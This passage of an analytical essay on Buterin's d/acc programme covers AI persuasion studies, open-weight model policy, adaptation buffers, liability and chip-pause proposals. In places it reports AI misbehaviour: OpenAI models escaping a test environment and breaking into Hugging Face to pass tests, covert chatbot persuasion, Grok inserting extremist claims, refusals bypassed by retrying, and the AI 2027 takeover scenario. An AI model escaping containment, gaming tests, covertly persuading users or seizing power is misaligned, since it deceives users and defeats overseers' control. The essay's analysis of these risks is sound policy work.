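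If the system is copied abroad, a government that punishes critics could also frighten honest raters away or organise its supporters to pose as independent ones. The algorithm would then find agreement among people who all feared the government or all worked for it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company to consider human rights in each country before expanding the system there, and called for safeguards in repressive ones.

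### AI that changes minds

Community Notes was designed for public posts, but AI may be most persuasive in private conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9.

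The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later spent about eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as they did.

This suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

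AI also got people to act. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

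AI can use the same persuasive ability to spread truth or falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had about 4,000 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

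Some of the other results favoured the truth. Later corrections reversed the harm, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. People who had heard the case against a conspiracy also wrote noticeably better practice posts for social media, while hearing the case for one had little effect on what people wrote. These findings are useful to a company that wants its chatbot to be honest, but they offer less protection against someone who runs their own model and wants it to lie.

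### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in these studies agreed to have a long conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to one. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but raised the subject only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their mind.

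Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect of the open conversation was equivalent to 21 percentage points and that of the covert persuasion to 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue for basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every version of the chatbot. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. This rarity only partly explains the chatbot's weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the covert arguments moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive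 than a sustained argument.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds but would also be easier to catch.

The experiment may underestimate what a determined company could do, since the company could train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. The participants also knew that they were in a study. But the experiment may overestimate the effect in other ways, because the researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions and paid people to use the chatbot often. Even a shift of 1 point could matter in a close election, because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if such a powerful tool worked in the real world,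 people should have seen its effects by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, but the field experiment gives some reason to think he is right so far.

### Cheap claims and scarce raters

AI has strengthened persuasion more than it has strengthened Community Notes. A persuader with a willing listener can use everything AI produces, including dozens of claims in a few minutes. AI also produces notes quickly, but each one has to wait for people with different views to read and approve it. Private conversations can't get notes at all, because other users never see them.

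The difficulty of getting people to listen currently limits persuasion. That gives defenders some time, though this difficulty could change if more people routinely discuss politics with chatbots. Defenders can use conversation too, since an AI can argue someone out of a conspiracy theory as well as into one. But the person then depends on whoever controls the AI. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

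Velez and colleagues suggest a defence that suits d/acc better. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors can send it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers change politically. Many groups could do this without the company's permission. These audits would work less well against a chatbot that behaved differently with each user.

Correcting one more misleading public post probably takes no less effort than producing it. If a note needs 20 ratings and each takes a minute, rating it takes volunteers 20 minutes, while an AI can write another misleading post in seconds. Defence does better against claims that people copy, because X can attach a note about an image to every post that uses the same image, sometimes thousands of them. Spread over 1,000 posts, 20 minutes is little more than a second each. But an attacker with a good image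 generator can make a slightly different picture for every post, and X would then have to recognise that they all make the same claim.

Community Notes also depends partly on a central operator. No official decides which notes are true, and outsiders can check the calculation. But X admits the contributors, runs the main AI writers, and can change the rules or close the system at any time. Users who objected could copy the published code, but they couldn't attach their notes to posts on X.

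Stronger AI will probably narrow the defender's advantage unless the supply of trustworthy raters grows. Better models should write more accurate notes sooner, but they should also make it cheaper to run fake raters with years of plausible history. Zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that Buterin promotes, could help by letting contributors prove that they hold a valid identity document and have only one account, without telling X who they are. But everyone would have to trust governments not to issue documents for people who don't exist.

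## Open-weight models: whether defensive AI can be widely shared

Supporters of d/acc want people to be able to protect themselves without asking permission, but many of the best AI defences so far have come from models that a few companies control. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Attackers can download them too, so d/acc's goal of decentralisation depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same model.

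### What a release allows and prevents

A clinic that uses a closed model has to send its data to another company, which can raise the price, change the model or close the clinic's account. If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its data stays private and nobody can take the model away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that users can adapt such a model to their own tasks, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. But weights are much harder to inspect than source code, which a programmer can often read to see what a program does. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by looking at trillions of numbers.

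In return, the developer gives up most of its control. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this once people have their own copies. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers didn't need to do so with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

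Owning a model doesn't make people fully independent either. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Just loading it would take about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, though they could switch to another if it treated them badly. Smaller models are easier to own. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI of a given time within a year.

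Users also need somebody to train the next model. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. A clinic could keep its old model forever, but that model would gradually fall behind the ones attackers use.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a website-building test. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

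A security incident the same month gave supporters of open models an unusually good example. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were looking for information to help them pass OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after safeguards on American closed models hindered the investigation. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads".

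Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics suspected the two companies of seeking rules that would hold back their competitors. Two days later, Microsoft's public letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defended open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI itself.

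The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. Much of this is close to Buterin's own position.

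Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. Instead, he proposed keeping advanced chips out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it.

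Amodei didn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails testing. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard and try again, but users can strip the safeguards from an open one, so its developer might have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Strict testing could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market even without a ban.

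The American government chose a different course. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government planned to review the most advanced models before release. The review is voluntary and exempts open-weight models made by American companies, as *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported. The Chinese news agency Xinhua added that exempt models might be reviewed later if their abilities improved sharply. By October the government still hadn't published the plan, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The exemption makes little sense on safety grounds, because testing before release is the last chance to catch a problem in an open model, whereas a company can still correct a closed one afterward.

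### Who gains more

The best argument for openness is that many defenders can't get restricted models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to a few hundred organisations at most, and a small hospital or a volunteer programmer was unlikely to be among them. They could use a publicly available closed model, but its safeguards may block them, because a defender studying malicious code asks many of the same questions as an attacker writing it. Open models are also cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also points out that restrictions won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced AI.

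The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument. The closed models failed as defenders because of their safeguards, and a company could fix that by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. Hugging Face also employs people who can set up an open model during an attack, and few hospitals have such staff. However, the models that broke in were also closed, so keeping their weights private did not protect anybody from them.

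Critics reply that defenders can have a tool and still be unable to act on what it finds. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Delangue thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is probably true for a flaw in a widely used program, since one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but Papadatos is probably right about a hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody updates any more.

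Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions. Those tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the answer also depends on things they can't measure, such as how quickly hospitals install patches and how many buildings filter their air.

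Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Open models threaten the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies buy chips, that Hugging Face's business is sharing models, and that academics depend on open models for their research. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence about which side is right.

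### Why new abilities spread

Even if nobody released any weights, dangerous abilities would eventually spread, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h is the amount of computation that money buys, and f_a is the performance that the computation produces. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

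Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips have doubled in computation per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months, or cut it by a factor of about 160 in four years. This fits their example, in which the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train, an equally good one would cost $10 million in less than two years and $1 million in under four. Language models may not follow the same trend, but their costs have fallen quickly too.

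When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover each new ability first, and have usually moved on to something better by the time a smaller company catches up.

Releasing weights greatly speeds up the access effect, because someone who downloads Kimi K3 pays nothing for its training. The performance effect may still help defenders, since leading developers can use their newer models to find flaws before anyone with an older model does. But Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to fall short in some fields. For example, even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

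The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Once a model can do something about as well as anyone could want, a better model adds little, and everybody else catches up. This helps defenders when the task is finding flaws in a finished program, because they can eventually remove them all, but it helps attackers when the task is explaining how to make a known pathogen, because a better explanation doesn't protect people from the disease.

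### The adaptation buffer

The delay between leading developers reaching a capability and everyone else reaching it gives people time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep terrorists from ever getting dangerous models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to advanced AI as well as limit what models can do.

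Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but objects that a permanent restriction on an AI ability gets harder to maintain every year. She compares it to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb keeps falling. At first, governments could watch a few mines and factories. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Governments can more realistically keep track of the most advanced models, since those need huge numbers of chips, but a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, and such models keep getting cheaper.

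She would therefore use the delay to build defences, many of which don't involve AI. Governments could plan for recovery from a major cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, require companies to screen DNA orders, and help water and power companies improve their security. Developers could build new hacking abilities into defensive software before attackers get them.

People can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying the release of open models, which Toner supports doing for a year or two. If open models are six months behind the leading models, and testers can see an ability coming six months before it first appears, defenders have a year to prepare.

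Toner acknowledges that this might not work. AI might advance so quickly that defenders face several new threats at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines that were more capable than humans and acted against them.

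### How far behind open models are

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it was up to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. However, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

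The gap looks smaller on general tests. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months in an October 2025 estimate. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, judged Kimi K3 similar to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April, but behind the best closed models of July. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) warns that a single number hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

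Kimi K3 shows how much this can matter. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested whether models could write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. With their safeguards switched off, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

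The testers also had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and if each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had nobody defending it and failed attempts set off no alarms.

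Measuring the gap in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now". A six-month gap could therefore mean a larger difference in ability than a ten-month gap did in 2025. This helps defenders who have the best models, but each open release may also bring more new dangers at once.

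### What defenders can finish in six months

The buffer is useful only if defenders can finish their work before it runs out. Suppose open models are six months behind. A browser company that finds and fixes the flaws in its software in a month has plenty of time. A volunteer who has 30 serious flaws to fix and needs two weeks for each would take about 14 months. A water company might need five years to replace old equipment.

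| Defender | Time needed | Time exposed with a 6-month buffer | Time exposed with a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser company | 1 month | None | None |
| Volunteer with 30 flaws | 14 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Water company | 60 months | 54 months | 48 months |

Doubling the buffer helps the volunteer a great deal, the water company very little and the browser company not at all. A second programmer would help the volunteer even more. Two people could fix the 30 flaws in seven months, leaving only one month of exposure without delaying any model's release. Paying maintainers also fits d/acc better, since it doesn't require anyone to decide who may use AI.

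Defenders have not used the time well so far. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the company still listed very few of the model's findings as fixed. A gap of six or seven months would put the release of an equally capable open model in October or November, though AISI cautions that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match an advance as large as Mythos.

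Even the browser company has less time than the table suggests. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had used Firefox's security fixes to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the corrected code but not yet sent it to users. A head start in finding flaws doesn't help when attackers can learn the flaws from the fixes, but the developers could reduce the danger by sending out updates as soon as they publish the code.

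In biology, a few months would be enough to order respirators or tighten the screening of DNA orders, but probably not to filter the air in most buildings. Screening is especially useful because it still works after the dangerous knowledge has spread.

Where no defence exists, the buffer only postpones the attack. If somebody could use an open model to make mirror bacteria, six months of warning would not protect forests or wild animals. Pilz and colleagues think governments should prepare to restrict abilities that heavily favour attackers. Those restrictions have to come before anyone releases the weights. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain bottlenecks but can't give developers back control of weights they have published.

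Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait. He expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, and he thinks governments will act after the first small disaster. Most biological attacks by terrorists have killed nobody, so an early AI-assisted one might kill only a few people. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that this warning might never come. He doesn't address the fact that a government that panicked and stopped the next release still couldn't delete the copies people already had. His plan works only if those models are too weak to cause the large disaster.

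### Early access and staged release

Developers have options between publishing a model at once and keeping it private forever. In a staged release, they give a small group access first, then widen access as defences improve. Anthropic began this way with Mythos. Pilz and colleagues favour giving weights only to responsible researchers, which would allow some outside scrutiny without a public release. A developer could also promise to publish the weights after a fixed delay, or keep the model private and share only the repairs it produces.

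None of these arrangements is fully decentralised, because somebody has to decide who goes first, but some leave that person with more power than others. A developer that publishes its repairs lets everyone benefit, although it still chooses whose software to examine. A fixed delay limits the developer's power further, since everyone knows when early access will end. Early access with no end date is the hardest to reconcile with d/acc, because defenders depend on the developer for as long as they need the model. It would help if several competing companies, or independent bodies in different countries, could each give defenders access, so that a hospital turned away by one could try another.

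Even a fixed delay has a weakness that follows from the performance effect. Suppose companies release every model's weights after six months. Each model's advantage would be brief, but its developer would have a better one by the time it became public, so the same few companies would always be six months ahead. Everyone else would have to defend themselves with older models. Those may be good enough against criminals, who would have the same models, but they would offer little protection against the companies themselves or a government that controls them.

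## Buterin's answers to short timelines, and the centralised alternatives

Cleaning the air in most buildings or replacing the equipment in an old waterworks takes years, and powerful AI may arrive sooner. In January 2025 Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his programme. As he summarised it, his critics thought people could build all the defences he wanted if strong AI were 50 years away. But they expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years later, so they thought people also had to slow dangerous AI down. He admitted that his first essay had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

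He then asked what regulation he would support if superintelligence might be five years away. He wanted rules that would not go out of date. A failed Californian bill, SB 1047, had covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own from safety rules. He proposed two stopgaps: legal liability and a pause button for AI hardware.

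### Liability

Under liability rules, whoever causes harm has to compensate the victims. Buterin would start by holding an AI's users liable, since they decide what to do with it. He expects them to prefer AI that follows their instructions, which would give developers less reason to build systems that act on their own. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, so he would also consider holding developers and AI service providers liable.

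Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI hijacked a laboratory's machines to make a virus, the laboratory would have to pay, so it would have a reason to secure them beforehand. This suits d/acc because no official has to decide which protection each laboratory should buy.

However, nobody can lose more than they own. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million in assets, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that an AI hijacks its machines and does $1 billion of damage. Security that halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year. But the laboratory can lose at most $10 million, so it won't pay $100,000 for security that saves it only $5,000 a year. A law could require the laboratory to insure itself against the full $1 billion. Its insurer could then afford to take up to $500,000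 off the premium in return for better security.

Liability also can't deter an army that ignores the courts, and nobody could sue after an attack that killed everyone. It might make more small clinics depend on large cloud companies. Still, owners could start improving their security as soon as such a law passed, before any lawsuit.

### A pause button for AI chips

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

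In the version he describes, every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shuts the chip down unless it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while stopping everyone else's. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

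This kind of pause wouldn't stop people from finding algorithms that do more with fewer chips. If better algorithms kept halving the computation needed every nine months, as they did in image recognition, developers who had lost 90% of their computing power could match their old models after about 30 months. The table also shows what would happen if AI researchers sped up this progress.

| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | When they would offset a 90% cut | When they would offset a 99% cut |
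|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |

A 99% cut would therefore hold for two years even at the faster rate, while a 90% cut might not. Progress would probably slow during the pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

A bigger problem is that chips already in use don't have the component. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and all new chips have the component from the day a treaty takes effect. After three years, the old chips would still supply about an eighth of the total. Shutting off all the new chips couldn't cut computing power by 90% until about three years and four months after the treaty took effect, or by 99% until more than six and a half years after. If superintelligence is five years away, governments would have to start almost immediately. They could order older data centres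 to close, but Buterin distrusts legal orders because governments can exempt their armed forces from them.

He regards both proposals as temporary because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can about five years later. Suppose that, without a pause, a dangerous AI ability would reach supercomputers in 2030 and laptops in 2035. A perfect two-year pause would move those dates to 2032 and 2037. A water company that began a five-year replacement of its equipment in 2030 would finish in 2035, two years before criminals could use the ability on laptops but three years after the owner of a supercomputer could.

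Five years may be too optimistic. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI of a given time within a year, which suggests that some abilities spread much faster. With a one-year delay, the laptops would catch up in 2033, and the water company would finish two years late.

The pause is also only partly decentralised. Each of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. This power is less dangerous than most, because a body couldn't use it to favour a company or spy on anyone, though it could threaten a shutdown to get its way. The system would also be fragile. If each body delivered its signature on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of a full year with none missed would be 0.999^156, or about 86%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make an accidental shutdown very unlikely, but two bodies could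 then keep the chips running when the third wanted to stop them.

The scheme would also need inspectors in chip factories and data centres, and agreement between governments that distrust one another. Buterin would accept this much central organisation if it restricts everyone equally.

### Paying for defence

Even with more time, somebody has to pay for the defences. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when buyers benefit from it themselves, as airline passengers do, but undersupply it when most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $500, saves it $200 in staff illness and saves everyone else $2,000. The restaurant won't buy it, even though society would gain $1,700.

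Buterin has spent years on ways to fund such public goods. Gitcoin Grants uses quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project should receive $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives $100. In practice, the sponsor has a limited budget and scales the payments down. The formula rewards broad support without a committee, but a cheat who splits $100 between 100 fake accounts looks like 100 supporters.

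Buterin acknowledges a different weakness, that the system can become a popularity contest in which projects people see every day get funded and software that works in the background gets nothing. The blockchain network Optimism instead asks a small group of experts to reward projects, which reduces the influence of popularity but favours the experts' friends. In Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of comparisons the jurors don't have time to make.

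These experiments have distributed substantial sums, but little relative to the need. Gitcoin Grants has distributed more than $50 million since 2019, much of it to open-source software and Ethereum projects. That is less than 1% of the roughly $8 billion it would cost to put cheap air cleaners in American commercial buildings. Buterin reports that several recipients of grants from Balvi, his fund for work on airborne disease, are building successful open-source businesses. But he conceded in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

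Two other examples are better evidence that public-goods funding works. Let's Encrypt has protected huge numbers of websites on a few million dollars a year. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and economists later estimated that the scheme had saved about 700,000 lives. The vaccine scheme relied on governments to decide what to buy, so it supports the defensive half of d/acc more than the decentralised half.

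Start-up programmes rely on customers instead. The investor Entrepreneur First launched one for defensive companies in 2024, called def/acc. Such a programme can help a company that sells security software to banks, but it doesn't solve the restaurant's problem, because most of the people the filter protects still don't pay for it. The number of companies founded is also a poor measure of whether anyone is safer.

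### When defenders have better AI too

Critics often assume that an extremely capable AI would face a world with much the same defences as today. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a detailed example. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

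In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI in that scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

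He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Each measles case, which infects around 15 others, would then infect fewer than one, and the disease would die out. But he gave a range of 10 to 20 for the combined factor, and at the lower end each case would still infect 1.5 people. The factor of 4 for cleaner air is also far larger than any reduction in the care-home trials, though those covered only some of the rooms.

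Buterin doesn't expect people to win easily. He argues that even a decent chance of an attack failing would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. That may be true of an immediate attack, but a deterred AI could keep gaining influence and wait for a better opportunity.

His argument also requires that Consensus-1 can't disable other countries' defences by hacking them, doesn't control all the local police and security forces, and can't persuade people to leave themselves undefended. To rule out hacking, he again relies on developers using AI to remove their bugs before release. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates that an AI research tool compiled for him, which is weak support for such a large claim. His better argument is that an AI too weak to help people secure their most important code would hardly be the superintelligence that critics fear.

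To counter persuasion, Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that runs on their own device and warns them of manipulation. If there isn't time for that, he would begin with politicians, officials and programmers, who make the most urgent decisions. Each of them would then have an adviser slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. Starting with this group seems more practical than protecting everybody, but an adviser built on the same model as the persuader might serve the same interests.

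An adviser's loyalties matter because the plan needs a second AI that is both strong and willing to help. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. Buterin answers that defence is unrealistic precisely when one party gets very far ahead, so he wants AI abilities to spread enough to keep a balance of power. But he does not say that people should speed up the most advanced AI as long as they publish it.

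Critics also reply that a superintelligence might attack in a way nobody has foreseen. Buterin prepares for hacking, plagues and persuasion because people can already imagine them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long compared the situation to chess against a much stronger opponent, where a beginner can be confident of losing without being able to predict the opponent's moves.

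The chess comparison is a good warning against treating a list of three dangers as complete. It is less convincing as proof that defence is useless, because chess gives both players equal forces, and a beginner with an extra queen and two rooks might survive much longer. Secure machines and clean air take options away from an attacker whatever its plan. Buterin admits that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. Air filters and verified software also wouldn't stop companies and governments from gradually handing their decisions to an AI because it made better ones, in which case the AI might not need to attack.

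Buterin called his own arguments speculative. He still favoured delaying superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware, and thought it would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three. He disagreed with the scenario about whether humanity's survival must depend on the good intentions of a single leading AI.

### A state monopoly

If that dependence is unavoidable, one might prefer a government to a company. Under a state monopoly, one government or a small alliance would own the most powerful AI, guard its weights and deny the necessary chips to everyone else. The best argument for this is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first bombs, even though physicists everywhere understand how they work. Advanced chips are also a good target for control, since the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest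 circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips.

A government that controlled the most dangerous tools wouldn't have to defend every hospital and water company against them. It could still use its AI to repair software or design vaccines, and share the results with everyone. Voters in a democracy can also remove their government, but not a company's chief executive.

But the history of nuclear weapons is much stronger evidence that a few states can keep others out than that one state can keep a monopoly. The American monopoly lasted four years, and spies helped end it. Model weights are easier to steal than a bomb factory, because even those of the huge Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that a country seeking an AI monopoly would risk sabotage by its rivals.

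Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that America should race to a decisive lead and then, as Buterin describes it, essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. He also considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI disaster, and a monopoly would give them control of the technology.

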